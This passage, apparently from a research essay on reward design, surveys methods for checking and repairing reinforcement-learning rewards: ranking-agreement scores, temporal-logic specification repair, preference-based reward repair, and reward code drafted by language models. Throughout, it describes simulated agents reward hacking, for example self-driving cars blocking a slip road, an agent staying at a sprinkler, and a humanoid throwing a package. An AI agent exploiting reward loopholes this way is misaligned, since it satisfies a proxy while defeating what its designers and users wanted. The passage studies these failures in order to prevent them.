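Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many participants' rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But participants tended to make the same mistake, and inverse reward design, as proposed in 2017, uses a simple model of error that does not allow for shared biases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave modeling such biases to future work.

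### Comparing rankings instead of training agents

Watching trained agents is slow and shows only the behaviour that training happened to produce. A designer can also check a reward against behaviour that someone has already judged, much as Knox and colleagues did with the crashed and parked cars. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of check into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

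σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. This measure is a version of the Kendall's tau that Booth and colleagues used.

Their driving example uses the scores given earlier: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash, with an average score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks success first, then the gamble, then parking, then the crash. A sensible person would put parking above the gamble. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The one disagreement,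 over whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash, matters more than the other five pairs together. The coefficient counts disagreements without weighing their importance, so engineers also need to check which pairs the rankings disagree on.

The only human input the coefficient requires is a ranking, which the patient could supply herself by comparing twelve recorded scratches. In the Hungry Thirsty domain, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. However, the recordings have to be varied, because if none of them includes a bruise, a reward that doesn't penalize bruises can still get the maximum score of 1.

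Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty, repeatedly choosing the better of two ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mental workload at 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and chart. However, the researchers had generated the "domain expert" ranking that participants were matching themselves, from the same count of hunger-free steps by which they later judged the agents. The study therefore shows that people make good use of a summary of a known standard, but it does not test whether a ranking captures an unstated one.

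*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that. In this second study, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. This time one of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. Participants could watch 15 of the pairs. After every change of weights, all 11 saw the total reward each clip would now receive, and six also saw the coefficient.

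Rewards from the six participants who saw the coefficient trained landers that touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it (p = 0.042). Those who saw it also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. With groups this small, one participant can change the result substantially. The control group's average success rate of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20, which is possible with five people only if one reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants with the coefficient adjusted their weights only slightly less often, 44 times on average compared with 50 without it.

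The researchers assumed that the eight features were enough to express the goal. The simulator's default reward supports this, since it uses the same kinds of feature and led to a landing on the pad every time. The participants' difficulty was therefore in finding the weights. A program that fitted weights directly to the 148 choices produced rewards that succeeded in 70 per cent of runs, about as often as those of the people who had the coefficient. If a reward has the right features, a few dozen rounds of hand-editing may do no better than learning from an expert's choices alone. Neither approach would reveal a missing ninth feature, except by leaving some of the expert's choices unexplained.

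### When a logical specification asks for too much

Engineers can also state an objective in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". A synthesis tool tries to construct a controller that satisfies the formula however its environment behaves. If no such controller exists, the tool can show why before anyone builds or trains anything.

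Suppose the engineers require that the arm eventually scratches whenever the patient asks for a scratch, and that it never moves while she is saying "stop". No controller can guarantee both, because the patient could ask for a scratch and then say "stop" at every step forever. The tool treats synthesis as a game between the controller and its environment, and this behavior is a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to win. It points to the engineers' unwritten assumption that the patient will eventually stop saying "stop".

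Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, automated the search for such missing assumptions. GR(1) is a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis is comparatively fast. Their method runs as follows:

1. The tool finds that the specification is impossible to guarantee and computes a counterstrategy.
2. It looks for patterns that hold every time the environment plays that way, such as "eventually she says 'stop' at every step".
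3. It negates each pattern to get a candidate assumption, such as "she falls silent again and again".
4. The user chooses a candidate, or the tool tries them in turn, and adds it to the specification.
5. If the new specification is still impossible to guarantee, the tool computes another counterstrategy and repeats the process, up to a depth that the user sets.

Several candidate assumptions can rule out the same counterstrategy, and some are much worse than others. Assuming "She never says 'stop'" would also make the arm's specification achievable. Alur and colleagues give a similar example, a controller that must answer requests with grants and keep issuing valid ones. A "clear" signal makes grants invalid, so the environment can win by keeping both the request and the clear signal on. The first assumption they try, that requests pause again and again, fails because the environment can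 still leave the clear signal on. Their tool then finds three sets of assumptions that work. Two of them imply that the clear signal never comes on, which Alur and colleagues warn may not match what the designer intended. The third forbids the signal only when there is no request and at the step after. Logic alone cannot determine which set is right, so the user has to recognise it.

A bad choice of assumption has serious consequences because the specification requires the controller to meet its guarantees only if the assumptions hold. If the engineers accept the assumption that the patient never says "stop", the specification no longer requires anything of the arm once she says it.

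The search can also miss good repairs. Alur and colleagues note that their method may find nothing within the chosen depth even if a solution exists. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) adds that searches of this kind keep adding assumptions to earlier ones without backtracking, so they never check some solutions. Repeatedly patching a reward function carries a similar risk, since an early patch may remain after the problem it was meant to fix is gone.

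Counterstrategies also reveal a gap in the specification only when no controller can meet the guarantees. If the engineers forget to limit the fingertip's speed, the specification is easier to satisfy, and the tool returns a controller without any warning.

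## Learning a correction when people can judge but not explain

Someone who repairs a reward by hand has to know what was wrong with it. The nurse could say that the arm pressed too hard, but the patient can't explain what makes a scratch feel good. She can still say which of two scratches was better, much as people recognise a face without knowing how they do it. If her comparisons are reliable, a program can learn a correction from them that neither she nor the engineers have put into words.

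### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

The usual way to train an agent on such comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which learns a whole reward function from them. It generally assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

Here R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. If two scratches have equal totals, the patient is equally likely to prefer either. If one scratch's total is a point higher, she prefers it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95 per cent. The program learns a reward by searching for the function that makes her actual choices most probable.

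Starting from nothing is wasteful if the engineers have already written a reward that is partly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn only what to add to it. They call the method Preference-Based Reward Repair:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

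The state before a step is s, the action is a, and the state afterwards is s′. For the arm, the states are sensor readings. The proxy stays as the engineers wrote it, and a neural network computes the correction g. Any reward function can be written as the proxy plus some correction. The hope is that the correction is easier to learn than the whole reward, for instance because the proxy is wrong for only a few kinds of step.

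The method also needs a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task that gives the trained policy something to be compared with. For the arm, this could be a policy that copies a few scratches recorded from a nurse. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The engineers train a policy on the repaired reward. In the first round g is zero, so they train on the proxy alone.
2. They record some runs of the trained policy and some runs of the reference policy.
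3. The patient compares each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy.
4. The program learns a new correction from all the comparisons collected so far, and the next round begins.

In the first round, the arm saws at the patient's skin, and she prefers the scratch copied from the nurse. Her choice shows that the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order, but not whether it overrates sawing or underrates the nurse's scratch.

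### Which score to change

The program settles that question through its *loss*, the number that it tries to make as small as possible when it learns g:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is small when the repaired reward makes the patient's choices probable. This is the standard loss in RLHF.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy already ranked as she did. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction over a run, so it discourages the program from changing scores that were already in the right order.
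- L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred run only, so it discourages the program from raising that run's score but leaves it free to lower the other's.

The nurse's scratch scores 80 points under the proxy, and a minute of sawing scores 3,600. The program could put the nurse's scratch ten points ahead by adding 3,530 points to its score, making it 3,610 to 3,600, or by taking 3,530 points from the sawing, making it 80 to 70. L_pref is the same either way because the lead is the same. But for this pair, L⁻ is about 12.5 million if the program raises the scratch's score and zero if it lowers the sawing's.

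Lowering the overrated run's score is usually the better guess because most known cases of reward hacking, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, involve a proxy that rewards something too highly. Lowering the score also keeps the arm exploring. If the program instead gave the nurse's scratch thousands of extra points, the arm would learn to copy her and probably wouldn't try anything better. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the program collects more comparisons on which the proxy was right, so the patient's choices can eventually override the guess.

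### Four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which training on the proxy leads to reward hacking. The last column gives the number of comparisons in each round. In the pandemic task, for example, 79 runs of each policy make 6,241 pairs.

| Task | What the proxy leaves out or gets wrong | Result of training on the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
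|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdown even when infections are low | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low costs, poor health | Imitates a few runs of an automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Merging traffic | Counts average speed instead of journey time | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that nobody can slow the motorway | Imitates a few runs of a simulated driver | 361 |
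| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

They compared the method with several others. One trained on the proxy with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy, and collected no comparisons. Others learned a reward from scratch, with or without that penalty. The closest alternative was *residual reward modelling*, which Cao and colleagues developed at about the same time. It also adds a learned correction to a written reward, but it uses only the standard loss and compares runs of the current policy with one another. It trains several networks and collects comparisons for the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

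After two rounds, Preference-Based Reward Repair did much better than every alternative on three of the four tasks, and on the fourth, traffic, it matched learning from scratch. By the end it had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies did better than the reference policies it had started with. Over nine repetitions, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic.

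The tomato grid is simple enough that we can see why the others failed. In many of the 1,800 comparisons given to the agent that learned from scratch, the better run passed through more tomato squares. The agent learned that being in a tomato square was good, so it stayed in one. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The verdicts were correct, but the comparisons were consistent with both rules. A person able to explain their verdicts could have ruled out the wrong rule in a few words.

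Residual reward modelling failed for a different reason. Its agent headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way, so it learned from the comparisons to value those tomatoes and never explored the rest of the grid. Cao and colleagues had obtained strong results with robots that handle objects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led the robot much of the way to its goal.

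They also replaced each of the method's two starting points with something random. A random reference policy made little difference. Apparently the reference policy does not have to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough from the trained one. But when they replaced the proxy with a random neural network, the method did not come close to the best possible score on the tomato grid. The method therefore depended heavily on the proxy somebody had written down, and the comparisons filled in what that proxy had missed.

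### How far the tests reach

A program generated the preferences in these experiments from the true reward, because collecting so many from experts would have been too expensive. The researchers could also compute the true reward, which for the diabetic patient was a standard measure of health risk. The tests therefore show that a program can recover much of a hidden standard from verdicts alone, but not that it can do so when the standard exists only in somebody's judgement.

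Real judgements are also likely to be less consistent than simulated ones. On the tomato grid, slightly noisier preferences did no harm, but performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise setting. At that level, the simulated judge correctly ranked only 75 per cent of the time a pair it had previously ranked correctly 90 per cent of the time. The number of comparisons is another obstacle. A patient could sit through 38 one-minute scratches, 19 from each policy, but she would then have to make 361 comparisons before the arm improved once.

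In the insulin task, when the researchers trained new policies on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the patient's health eventually got worse. The reward still had a loophole that the shorter training had not found. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training did no harm or helped. The researchers advise training new policies for the same amount of time as during the repair, which is sensible engineering advice but leaves the loophole in place.

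### Two guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two theorems about the method, which rest on different assumptions and concern different versions of it.

In each round, the method compares two policies, which fall short of the best possible policy by some average amount. The sum of these shortfalls over T rounds is the method's *regret*. One theorem shows that regret grows no faster than the square root of T, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many rounds can therefore produce only about ten times as much regret, so the average shortfall per round keeps shrinking.

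The proof assumes that the true total reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features and weights stay within known limits. For the arm, this would mean that the engineers already had the right list of things to measure and lacked only the weights. The theorem therefore assumes that the expression condition holds.

It also applies to a more cautious variant of the method, which keeps track of every policy that might still be the best. When comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would not be informative enough, the variant compares the two candidates it is most uncertain about. Computing the set of candidates is infeasible for complex rewards, so the researchers left this step out of their main experiments. They tried the variant on three tiny random problems with 729 possible policies each, and regret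 grew more slowly than the theorem allows. They had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem does, because with too wide a margin the method never rules out any policy.

The other theorem, for the version without this step, shows that if two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. By then, the patient has compared the policy's runs with the reference runs. The policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so the repaired reward ranks none of its runs below a reference run. The repaired reward also matches every comparison she made, so she cannot have ranked any of the policy's runs below a reference run either.

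This argument assumes that her choices contain no errors and depend on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour at each step. It also assumes that she has compared every run that either policy can produce, and that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward. The experiments did not strictly meet these conditions, because they used noisy choices based on total reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and the standard it does guarantee is only as high as the reference policy, so the guarantee would be worth very little if the reference policy were random.

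The method can correct a proxy quickly, but it can also stop improving too soon. Suppose the arm can make 1,024 gestures. The proxy ranks sawing first and the ideal scratch second, and the reference policy always makes the same mediocre gesture. After one comparison, the program lowers the score for sawing, and the arm switches to the ideal scratch. If the patient compared gestures at random, it would take 512 comparisons on average before sawing came up. But if the proxy ranks a merely decent scratch second and the ideal one near the bottom, the arm switches to the decent scratch. The patient prefers it to the reference gesture, and the proxy already ranks them in that order, so nothing prompts another correction and the arm never tries the ideal scratch.

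### What reasons add to verdicts

People who cannot fully explain their judgements can often partly explain some of them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how a choice between two answers combines a judgement on many criteria into a single signal. Without any explanation, the learner may learn a superficial pattern, such as favouring longer or more polite answers.

Even a few reasons may prevent this. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons, some of which came with a stated reason. The reasons helped the model separate the feature that mattered from others that happened to accompany it. On a task called Pick, with cases unlike those in training, the model ranked 78 per cent of pairs correctly when a quarter of its training comparisons had reasons. A standard model trained without reasons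 ranked 54 per cent correctly, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A *generative reward model* is a language model that compares two answers by writing a critique and then choosing the better one. Developers usually reward it for choosing the answer that people preferred. With only two options, the model can easily choose correctly after a bad argument, and training then reinforces the bad argument too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also reward the model for writing critiques that resemble human ones. Where no human critique is available, another model estimates the resemblance. They report that this consistently works better than rewarding the choice alone.

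In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found little sign of that advantage when they ran the method themselves. They trained two language models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which included human critiques, and averaged the models' scores over seven tests.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdicts, plus resemblance to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
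| Verdicts, plus key points drawn from human critiques (EnGRICH) | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Their own method makes more use of what the critiques say. A separate language model turns each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A checker then compares the trained model's critique with a list of this kind and counts the points that match (m), are missing (u) or are wrong (e). If the verdict is correct, the model earns a bonus in proportion to

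2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If the model reaches the wrong verdict in all its attempts at a comparison, it receives the marked list for one of them and tries again. The program that writes the lists also learns to write them for comparisons that have no human critique.

The bonus improved the models' arguments as well as their verdicts. It cut the share of Gemma3-12B's correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique from 26 per cent to 17 per cent. GPT-5.5, another language model, judged how closely each critique agreed with the human one. Scores also rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of comparisons accompanied by critiques from none to 12,000. Some of that gain may be due to the language model that turned the critiques into key points, which supplied more guidance as the number of critiques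 rose.

Reasons added about three points on these seven tests, and far more on the unfamiliar cases in the Pick task. A patient who can choose but not explain may therefore be able to teach the arm to scratch well in familiar conditions. A few remarks from the nurse could help most when conditions change.

### Working out the reasons from the choices

When people give no reasons, a program can try to infer them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) train a language model to write grading rubrics using only people's choices between pairs of answers. They found that a poor rubric misleads the reward model that grades with it, so they measure whether each rubric moves the reward model towards or away from the answer people chose, and train on the resulting pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics. The reward model also learns to assess rubrics rather than always follow them. On RM-Bench, a test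 of reward models, the method scored up to 6.5 points higher than models that had learned to reason from the same choices.

People can read a rubric, unlike the correction g. If a program could write a rubric that predicted the patient's choices, her standard would be tacit only in Neuweg's weak sense, meaning that an observer can state it even though she cannot.

However, a rubric can predict choices without describing the reasons for them. "Slower is better" might fit everything the patient has chosen only because the slow scratches in the sample were also gentle. The engineers could test this by offering her a scratch that is slow and hard. She might also recognise her own standard when she reads it, although people can accept a plausible but wrong explanation of their behaviour.

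### Is a trained correction explicit knowledge?

Suppose the repair succeeds and the arm scratches just as the patient likes. She still cannot say what she likes, and nobody has written it down. Whether her knowledge has become explicit depends on what "explicit" means. Collins gives four meanings: *elaboration*, which is the closest of the four to making something clear in words, *transformation* of one pattern into another, *mechanisation*, and scientific *explanation*. In the mechanisation sense, a machine that does the job would be enough to make the knowledge explicit.

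Thornton's objection to the cycling robot applies here too. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he argues that Collins confuses a task with somebody's knowledge of how to do it. A skilled typist finds the keys without thinking, a beginner has to look for them, and a typing machine knows nothing, though all three carry out the same task. On Collins's account, the existence of the machine makes the typist's knowledge less tacit, even if she has never heard of it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". By the same argument, a trained arm would not change how the patient judges a scratch or help her describe it.

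Part of the disagreement is about the subject. Collins is interested in how knowledge passes between people, and he wants to analyse it as "stuff", apart from human experience. He also holds that only humans know anything, and admits he has not yet reconciled the two views.

It is unclear whether Collins would count the learned correction, which is a neural network, as explicit. In his reply to reviewers, he adds a point he had left out of his book, that building a machine makes something explicit because nobody would build one unless they could "use/interpret it". The engineers can use the correction to train a better arm, but they cannot interpret it. Thornton also quotes a passage from the book in which Collins lists neural nets, along with cats, dogs and paint sprayers, as examples of mechanisms at work and not of explicit knowledge.

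We can assess the objection to formal objectives without settling this. The objection rests on the premise that a formal objective contains only what somebody has stated. The repaired reward is an exception, because a program learns part of it from the patient's judgements. But given Thornton's argument, a successful repair would not show that the patient's knowledge had been merely unstated, because the arm might satisfy her even if she could never put that knowledge into words.

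### What the engineers can no longer read

The learned correction can fit the patient's preferences more closely than anything the engineers could write, but the engineers cannot read it. Their own penalty for pressing too hard is one line long. In three of the four tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied, the correction was a network with five hidden layers of 512 units, with more than a million weights between those layers alone. No single weight sets the limit on force. If the arm learns to avoid bruises, the engineers cannot tell from the weights whether it is responding to the bruise or to the lighting in the room where bruised patients were treated.

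They also lose the link between a correction and the failure that prompted it. A pathologist who doubts one of her ripple-down rules can look up the case that led to it and add an exception. The repair program relearns the whole correction each round from all the comparisons so far, so no part of the network corresponds to a particular complaint. If the patient changes her mind, her old choices stay in the data until somebody removes them.

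The engineers can still run some checks on the repaired reward without understanding how the network arrives at its numbers. They can calculate it for invented runs, as Knox and colleagues did with crashed and parked cars. Because the correction is separate from the written reward, they can also find the steps where it subtracts the most and watch recordings of them. If nearly all those steps involve a force above 2 newtons, they can write that limit into the proxy and learn a smaller correction. After several rounds, what remains in the network might be the feel of a good scratch or a loophole like the one in the insulin reward, and the engineers could not tell which from the weights alone.

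## Reward code drafted by language models and revised on feedback

Engineers can read a reward function written as a short program, unlike a correction computed by a neural network. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write such programs from a description of the task and revise them based on how an agent trained on them behaves. This automates most of the writing, training, watching and editing that human designers do. Researchers can also study the judge's role more easily, because they can change who or what judges the behaviour while keeping the rest of the loop the same.

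### Eight drafts for pressing a button

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the best-known system, which revises its rewards using a numerical score. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let users comment in plain language on videos of the trained robot. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) also had people choose between pairs of videos.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, divides the work of such systems into five stages. Its example is a real run of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm must press a button.

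1. *Generate.* The language model receives a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards. It does not see the *reference reward*, the one that came with the simulator. In this run it wrote eight candidates.
2. *Verify.* A program checks that each candidate runs and returns usable numbers. All eight passed. Some systems also test quality at this stage. One called CARD trains on a new reward only if the reward scores stored successful runs above failed ones.
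3. *Train.* Reinforcement learning produces a policy for each candidate, here with a million steps of practice each.
4. *Evaluate.* The system measures what each policy does. The policy trained on reward A had a success rate of 89 per cent, and the one trained on reward H had a success rate of zero.
5. *Select and revise.* Eureka kept A and dropped the other seven. It then gave the language model a record of how A's components, with names such as "reach", "press" and "center", had changed during training. The model used this to write a revised version of A for the next round.

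The same model wrote all eight drafts from the same description, so a designer who had asked for only one might have got H. Testing the drafts in the simulator was enough to separate good from bad, because it records whether the button went down.

### What a score can bring out

Eureka and its successors treat reward design as a search with two separate functions:

best reward = the R for which F(π_R) is highest

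Here π_R is the policy trained on reward R. The *fitness* F scores that policy, and somebody has to supply F before the search can start.

On the button task, F is easy to state but hard to learn from. An arm that moves at random will rarely press the button, and a record of failures alone doesn't show whether it is getting closer. R adds intermediate rewards, such as points for reaching towards the button. The search for R therefore solves a learning problem, and the objective was already complete before the search began.

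The search behaves differently when F omits a requirement. If meeting the requirement makes no difference to fitness, it has no influence on which rewards survive. If meeting it lowers fitness, selection works against it. A language model may still include the requirement in a draft, because it has learned from a great deal of text about how people like things done. For example, without being asked, it might give the scratching arm's reward a penalty for pressing hard. But if F counts only contact with the itchy patch, an arm trained without the penalty will probably score at least as well, and the penalty may not last beyond the first round. A requirement missing from the score therefore has to come from another source, and that source must also influence which rewards survive.

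Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because designers who could write a good fitness measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily. That is too strong for the button, where the measure is trivial to write and the reward is not. It is more convincing for driving, as one of their own results illustrates. They used their own fitness function to score driving in a simulated environment with heavier traffic than the original. An expert human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75. A car trained on REvolve's best reward lasted 135 steps on average and scored 0.68, though a passenger would probably see a much larger difference between the two drives.

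### A vision-language model as judge

A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text, so it can compare a video of a robot with the written instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that does this. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, reviews videos of each policy, and gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 with a reason. In one example, a humanoid robot scored 0.8 because it had walked near a package but not got behind it. RDA uses the average score to choose which reward to keep. Reasons that recur across videos guide the next revision, which can change the code and reword vague subtasks.

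In the package task, the humanoid is instructed to stand behind the package, maintain contact with it and push it to a target. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same instruction, language model and amount of training as RDA, but Eureka chose between rewards by success rate. Its humanoid threw the package at the target, while RDA's pushed it there. The requirement to maintain contact was not tacit, since it was in the instruction given to Eureka's language model, but the success rate did not measure it.

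This comparison is weaker evidence about unstated requirements. The benchmark had no written instructions for its humanoid tasks, so the researchers wrote them, and RDA then enforced those instructions. A vision-language model might also mark a policy down for something that no instruction mentions, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded how well each policy followed its instruction, and the main results include no human grades.

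Using one model both to write the reward and to review the video, as RDA does with GPT-5, also carries a risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through feedback in words, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. If the model does not account for bruises when it writes the reward, it may also miss them in the video.

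### What people's comments and choices changed

Human users can add a requirement that neither the score nor the instruction contains. Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to lie down, without specifying which way up. After watching the trained robot, the user commented that its torso was upside down. The language model rewrote the reward, and the robot trained on the new version lay down as the user wanted. Xie and colleagues also imagine someone asking a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to cause damage. In both cases, the user can state the missing requirement in a few words once a failure has shown that it is needed, which is typical of relational knowledge.

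In the researchers' other test of human comments, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. With some early rewards it never succeeded, but at most two rounds of comments raised its success rate to 100 percent. The improvement was smaller when the language model had written the first draft without an example reward. Everyone knew the goal from the start, so the comments improved the training without adding anything to the objective. The researchers wrote the comments in both tests themselves, after looking at videos and learning curves but not the code. They presumably knew more than a nurse would about what makes a reward trainable.

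Hazra and colleagues open with Polanyi's paradox and propose that language models guided by human feedback can turn people's implicit knowledge into explicit reward functions. They tested this on driving a car, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. In each generation, ten volunteers each compared 20 pairs of videos and ticked boxes for what was satisfactory and what needed improvement. The method used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, to turn their choices into a fitness score for each reward. GPT-4 then produced new rewards by changing one component of a parent or combining components from two. Training the driving policies for one generation of 16 rewards took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so a full run of seven generations took about two weeks.

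To find out what human feedback had contributed, the researchers also ran versions that replaced it with a hand-written fitness function and training statistics. New volunteers then compared the best policies. The table gives their Elo ratings, which all started at 1500. An expert human driver scored 1586 on the driving task.

| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
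|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback moderately improved both systems on all three tasks. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's lead of 46 to 72 points over its automatic version corresponds to winning 57 to 60 per cent of comparisons, and Eureka's lead of 79 to 123 points to winning 61 to 67 per cent. The researchers had the resources for only two runs of each search.

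It is harder to tell whether the feedback conveyed any tacit standard. It also raised the policies' scores on the hand-written fitness functions, which covered things the researchers already knew how to measure, and the fresh volunteers may have preferred those policies for that reason alone. A clearer test would be whether people still preferred the policies developed with human feedback over others that scored equally on those functions. The tick boxes limited volunteers to faults the researchers had listed, although their choices between videos could reflect anything they saw.

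### Six systems under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own language model, simulators and amount of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs the systems from shared code. The researchers reimplemented 14 methods and compared six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD, RF-Agent and R*) on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except for CARD's, which trained only four.

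REvolve did best overall, falling behind RDA only on the humanoid tasks, and no other system consistently beat the rest. However, BIRD ran REvolve without people and ranked its rewards by the benchmark's own measures. The result therefore supports REvolve's search method, which keeps many candidates, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. It is not evidence about human feedback, because none of the six systems received any.

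The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD where they applied, on nine tasks with five runs each. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the final version;
- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- letting the language model see the previous four turns of its work.

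Ranking by task success raised the benchmark score, which is unsurprising because the score on most of these tasks is task success. Most of the others had small or uncertain effects, including tips on reward engineering, a breakdown of the task into subtasks, and repeated judgements from a vision-language model. None of the 30 gave the system new information from a person about the desired behaviour.

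Later rounds also brought smaller and smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, so revisions mainly tune the coefficients and seldom change the structure. For the scratching arm, adjusting the weights on force and speed would not add a term for bruises. Tuning may also fit a reward to one training algorithm, as it did for many of the human designers in the study by Booth and colleagues.

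A further analysis used a measure called EPIC to find how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. EPIC is 0 for two rewards that lead to the same best behaviour and about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance for four systems was about 0.2 or 0.3, and it rose slightly over five rounds. Out of 40 combinations of system and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The revisions produced better policies without bringing the rewards closer to the one the benchmark's designers had written. Closeness to the reference reward did not predict a higher score.

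It is therefore unclear whether the feedback helped or the system only needed more drafts. The researchers had Eureka generate 16 candidates, either in a single batch or over several rounds of revision. The arrangement made little difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, but the single batch did worst on the other three. Feedback seems to matter mainly when the first drafts have not already solved the task.

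Finally, the researchers combined a few simple choices into two new systems that differ only in how they rank candidates. One uses the benchmark's reference reward (or its success flag), and the other uses a vision-language model's ratings of videos. The two systems took first and second place across the 21 tasks, so on tasks like these the model's ratings can be nearly as useful a guide as the benchmark's own measure.

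### Two people watch the results

A high benchmark score is useful only if the policy behaves as people wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors therefore rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated *completion*, meaning whether the policy achieved the task, and, for 214 of the clips, *naturalness*, meaning whether it did so in the way the rater expected.

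The two raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.54 between their ratings. However, they had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. With so few clips, a standard approximation puts the true correlation for naturalness between about 0.1 and 0.8. Some of the disagreement is also inconsistency within each rater, since when raters saw a clip a second time, their naturalness ratings had a correlation of only 0.71 with their earlier ones. Both raters also knew the tasks and the purpose of the study, so they may not judge as other people would.

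The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
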